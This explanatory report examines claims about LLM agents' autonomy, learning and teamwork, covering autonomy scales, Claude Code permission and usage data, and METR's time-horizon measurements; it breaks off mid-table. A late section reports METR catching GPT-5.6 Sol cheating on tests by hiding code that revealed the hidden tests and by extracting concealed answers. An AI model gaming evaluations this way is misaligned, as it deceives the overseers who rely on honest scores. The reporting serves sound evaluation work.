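# Autonomy, learning from experience and teamwork in LLM agents: what is claimed and what the evidence shows

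## What an LLM agent is and what is claimed for it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop with tools. The model's output specifies an action, such as a computer command, a file edit, a web search or a click in a program. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats until the model's output contains no further actions. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are the best-known examples, but companies also offer agents for legal drafting, spreadsheets and laboratory data.

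Since about 2023, researchers and companies have claimed that LLM agents work on their own, improve with experience, and cooperate as teams. Each claim has a weak version, which is often true simply because of how the software works, and a strong version, which only an experiment can settle.

### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a programmer has a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and one of its tests fails. She types "fix the failing test" into a coding agent.

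The harness, the software around the model, first builds the model's input. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) lists the parts of this input for Codex: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current working directory and, last, the user's request. The model receives no information about the programmer's machine except what the harness puts into this text.

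The model's reply is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call. Here the first reply is a request to run the tests. The harness runs them, adds the request and the output to the input, and sends the whole input to the model again. The output shows that the function returned "true" for the year 1900 instead of "false". The model's second reply is a request to read the file, where the code treats every fourth year as a leap year. The third is a request for an edit that adds the missing rule about centuries, and the fourth is a request to run the tests again, which now pass. The fifth reply is a short message saying that the bug is fixed. Because it contains no tool request, the loop ends and control returns to the programmer.

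Real jobs take more steps. In an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, an agent asked to fix a login bug reads several files, runs the tests three times and fixes an error found by a style checker. Bolin says an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single user message.

The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, whatever state the work is in. If the edit had been wrong and the model had skipped the second test run, the session would still have ended without an error and with the same positive message.

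### Fixed weights and a growing input

A model's weights are the many billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what it produces. They normally stay fixed during use. The fifth call in the example ran on the same weights as the first, and only the input had changed. For this reason, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe LLMs as inherently stateless in their survey of agent memory, *From Storage to Experience*, and place an agent's memory in a store outside the model.

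So the harness has to send the history again at every step, which gets expensive. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), then after 100 steps the history holds 100,000 tokens, but the harness has sent about five million in total. Bolin explains that Codex reduces the expense by adding only to the end of the input, so the server can reuse its earlier computation on the unchanged part.

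The context window is a hard limit on the number of tokens, input and output combined, that a model can handle in one call. When a long job approaches this limit, Codex replaces the older history with a shorter stand-in, a step called compaction. OpenAI acknowledged in its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that each compaction can drop details such as the reason an earlier fix failed.

A session is one continuous run with a shared history. If the programmer replies "now handle negative years too", the session continues, and the earlier test output and the edit are still in the input. If she opens a new session the next morning, the input no longer contains them, but the corrected file is still on disk, as are any notes that the harness saved and can load again. Persistent state is everything that remains outside the weights after a session ends.

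*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks done in sequence, puts the point in a formula. Write $\theta_n$ for the weights, $s_n$ for the persistent state and $e_n$ for the latest experience. Learning is an update $U_n$ that could in principle change both weights and state:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n).$$

With fixed weights the right-hand side reduces to $(\theta_n, s_{n+1})$. Whatever such an agent learns, it learns by changing the text and files that later reach its context window. (Developers can also train a model further on records of its work, which does change the weights, but that is a separate step and not something that happens as the agent runs.)

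Because the harness controls what reaches the model, a test score measures the model and harness together. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same models in different harnesses on 87 tasks, with and without skills (stored packages of instructions for a type of task). Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 43.0% of the tasks in Claude Code and 42.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. With skills written by human experts, it passed 61.2% and 53.1%, respectively. The gap between the harnesses grew from about one percentage point to eight when the model had skills to find and use.

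### Three claims, each with two readings

| Claim | Weak reading | Strong reading | Comparison that tests the strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent runs unattended | The agent finishes hard work unaided | The same tasks with and without human help |
| Learning from experience | The agent stores information | The agent does later work better because of what it stored | A stateful run against a reset run |
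| Teamwork | Agents exchange messages | The team achieves more than one agent would | The team against a single agent with the same task, tools and budget |

**Autonomy.** In 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues made an early version of the claim when they presented Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, as exploring and picking up skills without human intervention. The current wording is broader. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said they "can work autonomously for longer than any previous Claude models". This claim is about duration, so it fits the weak reading. The same announcement also makes a much stronger claim, that Mythos 5, with protein-design tools "but no human assistance", matched or beat skilled human operators, and that nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong drug candidates. It says a third result, in genomics, came from "largely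 autonomous" work with "only high-level human input", which is a different claim because it allows for some human involvement.

The protein study compares an unaided agent with human experts. This is good evidence about the quality of the agent's work, but it doesn't show how much a person's help would improve it. Measuring that requires running the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with someone available to answer questions and correct mistakes and once without. If an agent finished 80% of its tasks with help and 40% without (invented figures), half of its apparent success would depend on the helper.

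Companies' own documentation shows that an agent can work unattended for a long time and still not finish the job unaided. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to the model that the company released in November 2026, recommends one of the model's settings for "long unattended runs". It also warns that on long tasks the model sometimes ends a turn before the work is done, either listing what remains or stopping at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. OpenAI says that in Codex, GPT-6 Astra carries on with sensible assumptions if the user does not answer a question, but deliberately waits when the decision is consequential. An agent that waits at the right moment is arguably better designed than one that never does, but it has not finished the job unaided. Lists of achievements can also leave it unclear whether a model worked unaided. A single sentence in Anthropic's *Claude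 Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the models "helped our engineers complete" difficult software migrations and that they formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours (rewrote it so that a computer can check every step), but it mentions people only in connection with the migrations.

**Learning from experience.** Noah Shinn and colleagues presented Reflexion (2023) as an agent that does better on later attempts because it keeps written comments on its failures. Anthropic similarly claims that Fable 5 "improves its outputs using its own notes". Its evidence comes from Slay the Spire, a card game that players restart many times. Access to memory files improved Fable 5's play three times more than it improved the play of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8.

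This comparison with and without memory is at least the right kind of evidence. But a ratio of gains doesn't show their size, because gains of one and three points give the same ratio as gains of ten and thirty. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether the notes carried lessons from one game to the next or only helped the model keep track of a long game in progress. Keeping track of a game would be useful record-keeping, and it is roughly what OpenAI claims for the notes that GPT-6 Astra keeps across context windows, whose stated benefit is preserving details.

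Luo and colleagues sort memory systems into three stages: storage of raw records, reflection that corrects or criticizes them, and experience, meaning general rules drawn from many records. The stages describe how much the stored text has been processed, not how much the agent has learned, since a general rule can be wrong or the model can ignore it. *Continual Learning Exam* similarly argues that when files and application records persist in a benchmark, the agent can continue its work, but this does not establish that it has become more capable.

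The direct test of whether an agent learns from experience is to run it through the same tasks twice. In the stateful run the agent keeps what it has stored, and in the reset run the experimenter wipes the store before each task. The gain from experience is the stateful score minus the reset score on the same task. The change in score over time doesn't isolate this gain, because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, if the tasks get harder and the stateful score falls from 60% to 50% while the reset score falls from 60% to 35%, the agent has still gained 15 percentage points from experience by the last task.

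In 2023 Guohao Li and colleagues built CAMEL, in which two LLM agents with assigned roles work on a task by writing to each other, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. They presented it as a step toward autonomous cooperation between agents. Teams of agents are now an ordinary product feature. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.2 recommends a low-cost setting for "fast, intelligent subagents", which are agents that a main agent starts to handle parts of a task. The guide also includes advice for users whose sessions start more subagents than the task needs, so the use of subagents does not show that they were useful.

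Luo and colleagues make the strong claim that dividing roles and seeking consensus can "overcome bottlenecks in the cognition of individuals". Testing this claim requires a single-agent baseline, meaning one agent with the same task, tools and total budget as the team. The budget matters most, because five agents that each have the lone agent's budget have five times its resources, and the lone agent might have done as well with that much.

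### Counting success over repeated attempts

The usual score in these comparisons is average success, the share of attempts that pass. Li and colleagues, for instance, aim for three attempts per task, average the results for each task and then average over the 87 tasks.

Two other measures treat repeated attempts differently. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

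$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \quad\text{and}\quad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

The same agent can look nearly perfect on pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and unreliable on pass^3, the chance that all three succeed. If an agent has a 70% chance of success on each independent attempt, all three fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so pass@3 is 97.3%. All three succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so pass^3 is 34.3%.

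Pass@k suits work where something can pick out the good attempt, as the test suite does in the leap-year example. When nobody checks the results, pass^k matters much more to a user who hands over the same kind of job every day.

The formulas assume that every task is equally hard for the agent, which is rarely true. An agent that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest also averages 70%, but its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 70%. OpenAI's figures for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, show the effect of unequal difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would have solved about 96% within four. Its failures must have been concentrated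 in tasks that it could hardly solve at all, where more attempts helped little.

An agent's attempts are also no longer independent once it remembers earlier ones. *Continual Learning Exam* gave agents either one submission per assignment or, if the first failed, feedback and a second submission. The second submission raised completion rates by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from using the feedback and some from having a second try. Separating the two would require a control group that gets a second submission without feedback.

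Extra attempts can inflate a team's results in the same way. If three agents work on a bug without communicating, and each has a 70% chance of fixing it, at least one will succeed 97.3% of the time, and running the test suite will show which fix works. One agent with three tries does equally well for the same money. On a task like this, a team of three has to succeed more than 97.3% of the time to show that communication helps.

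## What autonomy means and how much agents are given

A script that copies a folder to a backup disk every ten minutes can run for months with nobody watching, and it never asks for approval. But the work is trivial, the script fails as soon as someone renames the folder, and it had no part in deciding that the folder was worth copying. Whether the script counts as autonomous depends on which of five things the word means:

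- permission: which actions an agent may take without a person's approval
- running time: how long it keeps going unattended
- difficulty: how hard a task it can finish without help
- recovery: whether it can get back on course after a surprise, such as a missing file or a failed test
- goal choice: whether it decides for itself what to work on

The script has permission and running time but no other form of autonomy. The same can be true of LLM agents. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from Jellyfish Research, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, examined a small sample of very long Claude Code runs from 2026. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process. Another ran the same check every ten minutes and produced no output.

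An agent can be capable of difficult work but have almost no permission to act on its own. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that does well on benchmarks but must consult its user before each action.

Recovery is harder to attribute to the agent alone, because a person often helps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. When a session ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, it still ended in verified success 15% of the time if the user seemed to be an expert in the task, but only 4% if the user seemed to be a novice. The comparison holds the kind of work, its estimated value and the month constant. However, a model judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a session that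 went well may have made its user look more expert.

People still choose most of the goals. In the same sessions, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Even the planning decisions that Claude made usually fell within a job that someone had given it. Older definitions of autonomy don't require a system to choose its own goals. Under a 2005 definition from the US standards agency NIST, a system is fully autonomous if it can accomplish its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention.

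### Levels based on the user's role

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting companies' agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote control of undersea vehicles. To grade agents' autonomy, it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Each level is named after the role left to the user. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

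| Level and user's role | Division of work | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The user does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarizes reports |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The agent reads reports while the user analyzes data |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads but asks for expertise and preferences | The agent asks which literature to explore further |
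| 4. Approver | The agent contacts the user only about obstacles and consequential actions | The agent asks for a password and confirms the report's format |
| 5. Observer | The user can watch the agent or switch it off, but not steer it | The agent delivers a finished report |

Other scales use the same labels differently. For Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the user, and the agent takes the initiative. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, includes one that uses "consultant" for the AI, at a level where it acts only when a person invokes it. Another scale in the compendium runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that can do every task without oversight, so it combines how much a system can do with how much it is allowed to do on its own.

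Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from what it can do. They treat autonomy as a design decision, so developers can give different amounts of it to the same model with the same tools. For example, an agent that can use only a calculator could run all day in the background without supervision, while an agent with many tools might stop often for feedback.

Their proposed test partly undoes this separation. In what they call an assisted evaluation, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its score falls short of a threshold $T$, a user gives it the help that level 4 allows, then the help that level 3 allows, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. If $S(L)$ is the score with the help allowed at level $L$, the agent's level is

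$$L^* = \max\{L : S(L) \ge T\}.$$

Suppose the threshold is 80%. An agent that scores 60% alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with consultation (invented figures) gets level 3. If the developer then swaps in a stronger model that scores 82% alone, the agent gets level 5, although the product involves its user in the same way as before. So the test measures how much help an agent needs on those tasks, which depends on their difficulty as well as the agent's design. That measurement is useful, and close to the comparison with and without help that the strong claim of autonomy requires, but it isn't quite the property that Feng and colleagues define.

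### Scores based on the agent's code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score an agent's autonomy by reading the code of its harness, which they call orchestration code, rather than by running the agent. They give it a lower, middle or higher autonomy score on each of five attributes. Two concern impact: which actions the system can take, and in what environment. The other three concern oversight: whether the interactions between agents have a fixed order or limit, how often the system consults a person, and how well people can see what it is doing.

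The scoring relies on settings in the code. In AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, one setting determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only to decide when to stop, or never. Another determines whether code runs inside a container that protects the rest of the computer. Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications this way. Eight could run arbitrary code, and seven got the higher autonomy score on human involvement.

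The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For actions it was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework, which makes the code harder to judge. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks approval after every mouse click. More careful reading would not answer this, and neither would their three-point scale without more detail about what the person is approving. They don't score goal setting, since it depends on the model and on how people use the system.

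Claude Code shows how the two schemes differ in practice, because its user can choose between several permission modes. Under its original default, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains, every file write and shell command required approval, so nobody could start a large task and walk away. In auto mode, a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. In bypass mode there are no permission prompts at all. The documented settings allow a rough scoring:

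| Permission mode | Level by user's role | Score for human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 1 by its approvals, 3 or 4 by its planning | Lower autonomy |
| Auto mode | 4 | Middle |
| Bypass | 4, close to 5 | Higher autonomy |

Manual approval does not fit the user-role levels well. As at level 1, where the user is the operator, the agent takes no consequential action until the user approves it. But it also plans the whole job by itself, which a level 1 agent would not do. Even bypass mode falls short of level 5, because the user can still interrupt and redirect the agent.

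On the code-based scheme, the mode changes only the score for human involvement. Claude Code can run arbitrary shell commands in all three modes, so its actions always score high. Its environment also scores high unless the user turns on the built-in sandbox that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. The scheme therefore captures how much damage an unapproved action could do, which the user-role levels miss. But a user can switch modes mid-session by pressing Shift+Tab, so finding out which mode someone has chosen requires records of use rather than source code.

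### How people use Claude Code

The most detailed records come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analyzed millions of interactions from two sources. Claude Code, a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming, provided whole sessions. The public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude, provided much more variety. But Anthropic could not link separate API requests into sessions, so it examined 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls one at a time. Claude did much of the classifying, including judging how complex each task was and whether a person seemed to be involved.

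Anthropic measured how long Claude works in a single turn, which starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over the period, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then declined somewhat from mid-January.

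More experienced users gave Claude more autonomy. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that some may be changing a default they dislike. Part of the difference may also come from who stays, since people who gave up on the tool early never reach 750 sessions.

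Claude also limited its own running time by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic employees intervened per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

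Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The company suspects that many people approve individual commands out of habit, so a high approval rate may not mean that they have come to trust the agent.

Anthropic tested how well people review permission prompts by giving 1,053 paid testers a coding exercise in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic had a product change to justify. Still, the decline within sessions is what one would expect if approval becomes a reflex.

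By then a quarter of interactive sessions were starting in bypass mode. On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. After that date, a rise in sessions without manual approval is only weak evidence of users' trust, because many people will have kept the default.

Jellyfish's telemetry from the spring gives an outside check on running time. The median turn lasted one minute, close to Anthropic's 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. That upper figure is not strictly comparable with Anthropic's, because Jellyfish measured turns in whole minutes, included idle gaps and used data from its own customers.

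### Could the models handle more?

Anthropic concluded in February that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cited the steady growth of the longest turns, results from its own staff, and an outside estimate of what the model could do.

The argument from steady growth is that better models alone would have produced a jump with each release. Since the curve rose smoothly, something else must have contributed, and existing models could presumably have worked for longer all along. Anthropic lists growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product as possible contributors. Growing trust would support the conclusion that existing models could already have worked for longer, but a better product would not, because the same model would have been less capable in the earlier version.

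The length of the longest turns also depends on who is using the agent and for what. Anthropic suggests that the decline after mid-January came partly from an influx of new users and partly from people returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Similar changes could also lengthen the longest turns without any change in trust or ability. Jellyfish did see a jump with a new model, as turns at the 99.9th percentile rose above 150 minutes soon after Claude Opus 4.7 came out. They then settled near 90 minutes, within the previous model's range of about 70 to 100.

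The figures from Anthropic's staff are encouraging about the agent but provide little evidence of a gap between the freedom users give it and the freedom it could handle. When a model improves, people need to correct it less, so its success rate and its freedom would both rise even if users always gave it exactly as much freedom as it could handle. The two figures may also describe different sessions, since the success rate covers only the most difficult category of task.

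Anthropic takes its outside estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because METR's figure measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model runs. An agent that finishes five hours of human work in 20 minutes will produce a 20-minute turn. Most turns are also probably short because people ask for small things, not because they don't trust the agent with larger ones.

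So an overhang is plausible, but these data do not establish it. A direct test would vary only the amount of oversight. The closest evidence is Anthropic's report in August that business users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes for review. But those users chose to adopt it, and their teams may have been busier anyway.

Because Anthropic is studying its own product, it can see things that outsiders can't, such as how millions of people set their permissions. But it can't see whether a customer reviews an agent's work afterwards, and it says privacy constraints keep its researchers from inspecting the underlying conversations by hand. When the researchers checked the classifier, it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, including its finding that 73% of API tool calls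 appeared to have a person in the loop.

The company also has a commercial interest in concluding that its agents should have more freedom, and it used the study to argue against rules requiring human approval of every action. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that analyses published by AI labs "often answer the lab's questions". That spring it had let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, design their own studies of its usage data, although Anthropic still collected the data for them.

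### Permission widened in stages

A Claude Code user can remove all permission prompts at once. Utah is taking a more gradual approach with an AI that prescribes acne treatments. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a one-year pilot, approved for the company Nolla Health and ending on October 5, 2027, in which adults can get a first prescription through an app without an office visit.

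The physicians' role shrinks in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. In the last stage, physicians review only a weekly sample. In an earlier Utah pilot, for prescription renewals, physicians similarly review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class before full automation, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

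Only permission changes from stage to stage. The difficulty stays low by design, because the system covers only topical treatments, excludes severe acne and chooses from preapproved options. The system does not choose its goal. The user-role levels fit this case poorly, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the request, which here is the patient, while the role that shrinks is the physician's.

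The system may need federal as well as state approval. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and that the app may count as a medical device requiring federal review.

In a staged design, each stage produces evidence for the next, but 100 patients can reveal only fairly common mistakes. If the system made a serious error in 3% of cases, the chance of seeing none in the first 100 would still be about 5% (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). An error that occurred once in 1,000 cases would probably not appear before the physicians had moved on to reviewing samples.

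The evidence also depends on how carefully physicians check the system's recommendations. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of them in real cases. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes that figure as a sign that many of them are not reading the prompts. Physicians who are legally responsible for a prescription are likely to be more attentive than these programmers, but a high rate of agreement could still result from either a good system or tired reviewers. Adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, would show how many the physicians catch.

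## How long a task agents can finish alone

Usage records can show what an agent is permitted to do and how long it runs, both of which depend largely on settings, but measuring how hard a task it can finish without help requires a test. The best-known test is METR's time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the measure because benchmark scores are hard to relate to the real world. Most people can picture two hours of an engineer's work more easily than they can interpret a score of 70% on questions they have never seen.

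The agents in METR's tests work without human help, so the results bear directly on the strong claim of autonomy.

### From human times to a curve

METR's January 2026 version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by two Berkeley statisticians, gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as examples. A program grades each result pass or fail.

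METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires specialists with about five years' experience on average and asks them to work as quickly as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR drops failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For example, times of one, one and eight hours have an ordinary average of three hours and 20 minutes, but a geometric mean of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid human time, in some cases because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

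An agent then attempts each task, usually six or eight times, within limits on time and tokens. Software and human reviewers check for runs that passed by cheating, and METR normally counts those runs as failures.

The last step is to fit a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from four hours to eight. In March 2026, METR set out the formula in a note on its modeling choices. In a slightly rearranged form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

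$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, since $p$ is one half when $t = h$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by $2^{\beta}$. METR picks the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best explain the agent's passes and failures, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. Setting $p$ to 0.8 and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon:

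$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

One published pair of horizons is therefore enough to recover the whole curve. In August 2025, as the forum user tdko noted at the time, METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. In minutes, with an eight-hour task as $t = 480$:

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(137/25)} \approx 0.815, \qquad p(480) = \frac{1}{1+(480/137)^{0.815}} \approx 0.26.$$

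So GPT-5, with a horizon of just over two hours, should finish about a quarter of eight-hour tasks and fail a fifth of 25-minute tasks.

These percentages are averages over tasks that vary widely in difficulty. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

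The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent runs. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

GPT-5's 50% horizon is more than five times its 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6 the ratio is about ten: its 50% horizon is roughly 12 hours, and its 80% horizon, inferred from METR's adjusted figures, is roughly 1 hour 10 minutes. The ratio depends only on the steepness of the curve. If GPT-5's success fell sharply, with a $\beta$ of 3, its 80% horizon would be about 86 minutes instead of 25.

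The curves are shallow partly because the time a task takes a human is only a loose guide to how hard it is for an agent. An agent that completes some ten-hour tasks can fail a fiddly half-hour one. METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI separately and compared it with the task's human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

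Errors in the human times flatten the curve further. METR estimates that 80% of its experts' guesses fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. If a task listed at 20 minutes really takes 80 minutes, an agent's failure on it counts as a failure at 20 minutes and lowers the 80% horizon.

A model that became more reliable on very easy tasks could get a lower 50% horizon, the headline number. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Removing the easy failures made the best-fitting curve steeper, so it reached the 50% line at a shorter task length.

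Even an 80% success rate may be too low for someone who wants to leave an agent alone. Extending GPT-5's curve gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but this estimate is unreliable because the formula fits very short tasks badly. METR does not report 99% horizons, saying that they would require many more short tasks and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar.

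### The estimates and their revisions

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR was running out of tasks that could challenge better agents. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31.

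GPT-5's estimated 50% horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. If the curve relating its success rate to task length stayed equally steep, its expected success on an eight-hour task rose from 26% to 34%. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because older models' estimates fell and newer ones' rose, the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the change in trend to a slightly different mix of task difficulty.

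METR also replaced the software that runs the tests. On the old tasks, the switch alone raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered o3's from 94 to 78, though the intervals around these figures overlap widely. Across the whole suite, METR judged that the switch had a small effect compared with the new tasks.

The March correction changed how METR fits the curve. Its code had penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. This raised the 50% horizon for strong models, for the same reason that failures on easy tasks did. Removing the penalty on March 3 lowered recent models' 50% estimates by up to 20%.

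After the correction, Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March that forecast looked "much too conservative" to her, although she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

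METR's standard estimate for Opus 4.6 may be too high. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them the model's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. A version of METR's formula that uses the same steepness for every model predicts results on unseen tasks better than the standard version, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours. Correcting for errors in the human times might lower the standard estimate by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the amount.

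Some plausible corrections raise the estimates. METR's human times leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for those failures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. In the same analysis, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged, so the trend across models is more reliable than any one model's horizon, unless the errors grow with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests they might, because METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check this.

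On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours. Estimates above 16 hours depend on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few tasks whose human completion times are mostly guesses. METR also listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models with no published horizon. It does not try to cover every release, and it publishes only estimates it is confident in.

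### When the result depends on cheating

A single figure for the time horizon can be badly misleading, as METR's (2026) June test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that stated the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same runs.

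| Model and treatment | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, January 2026 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
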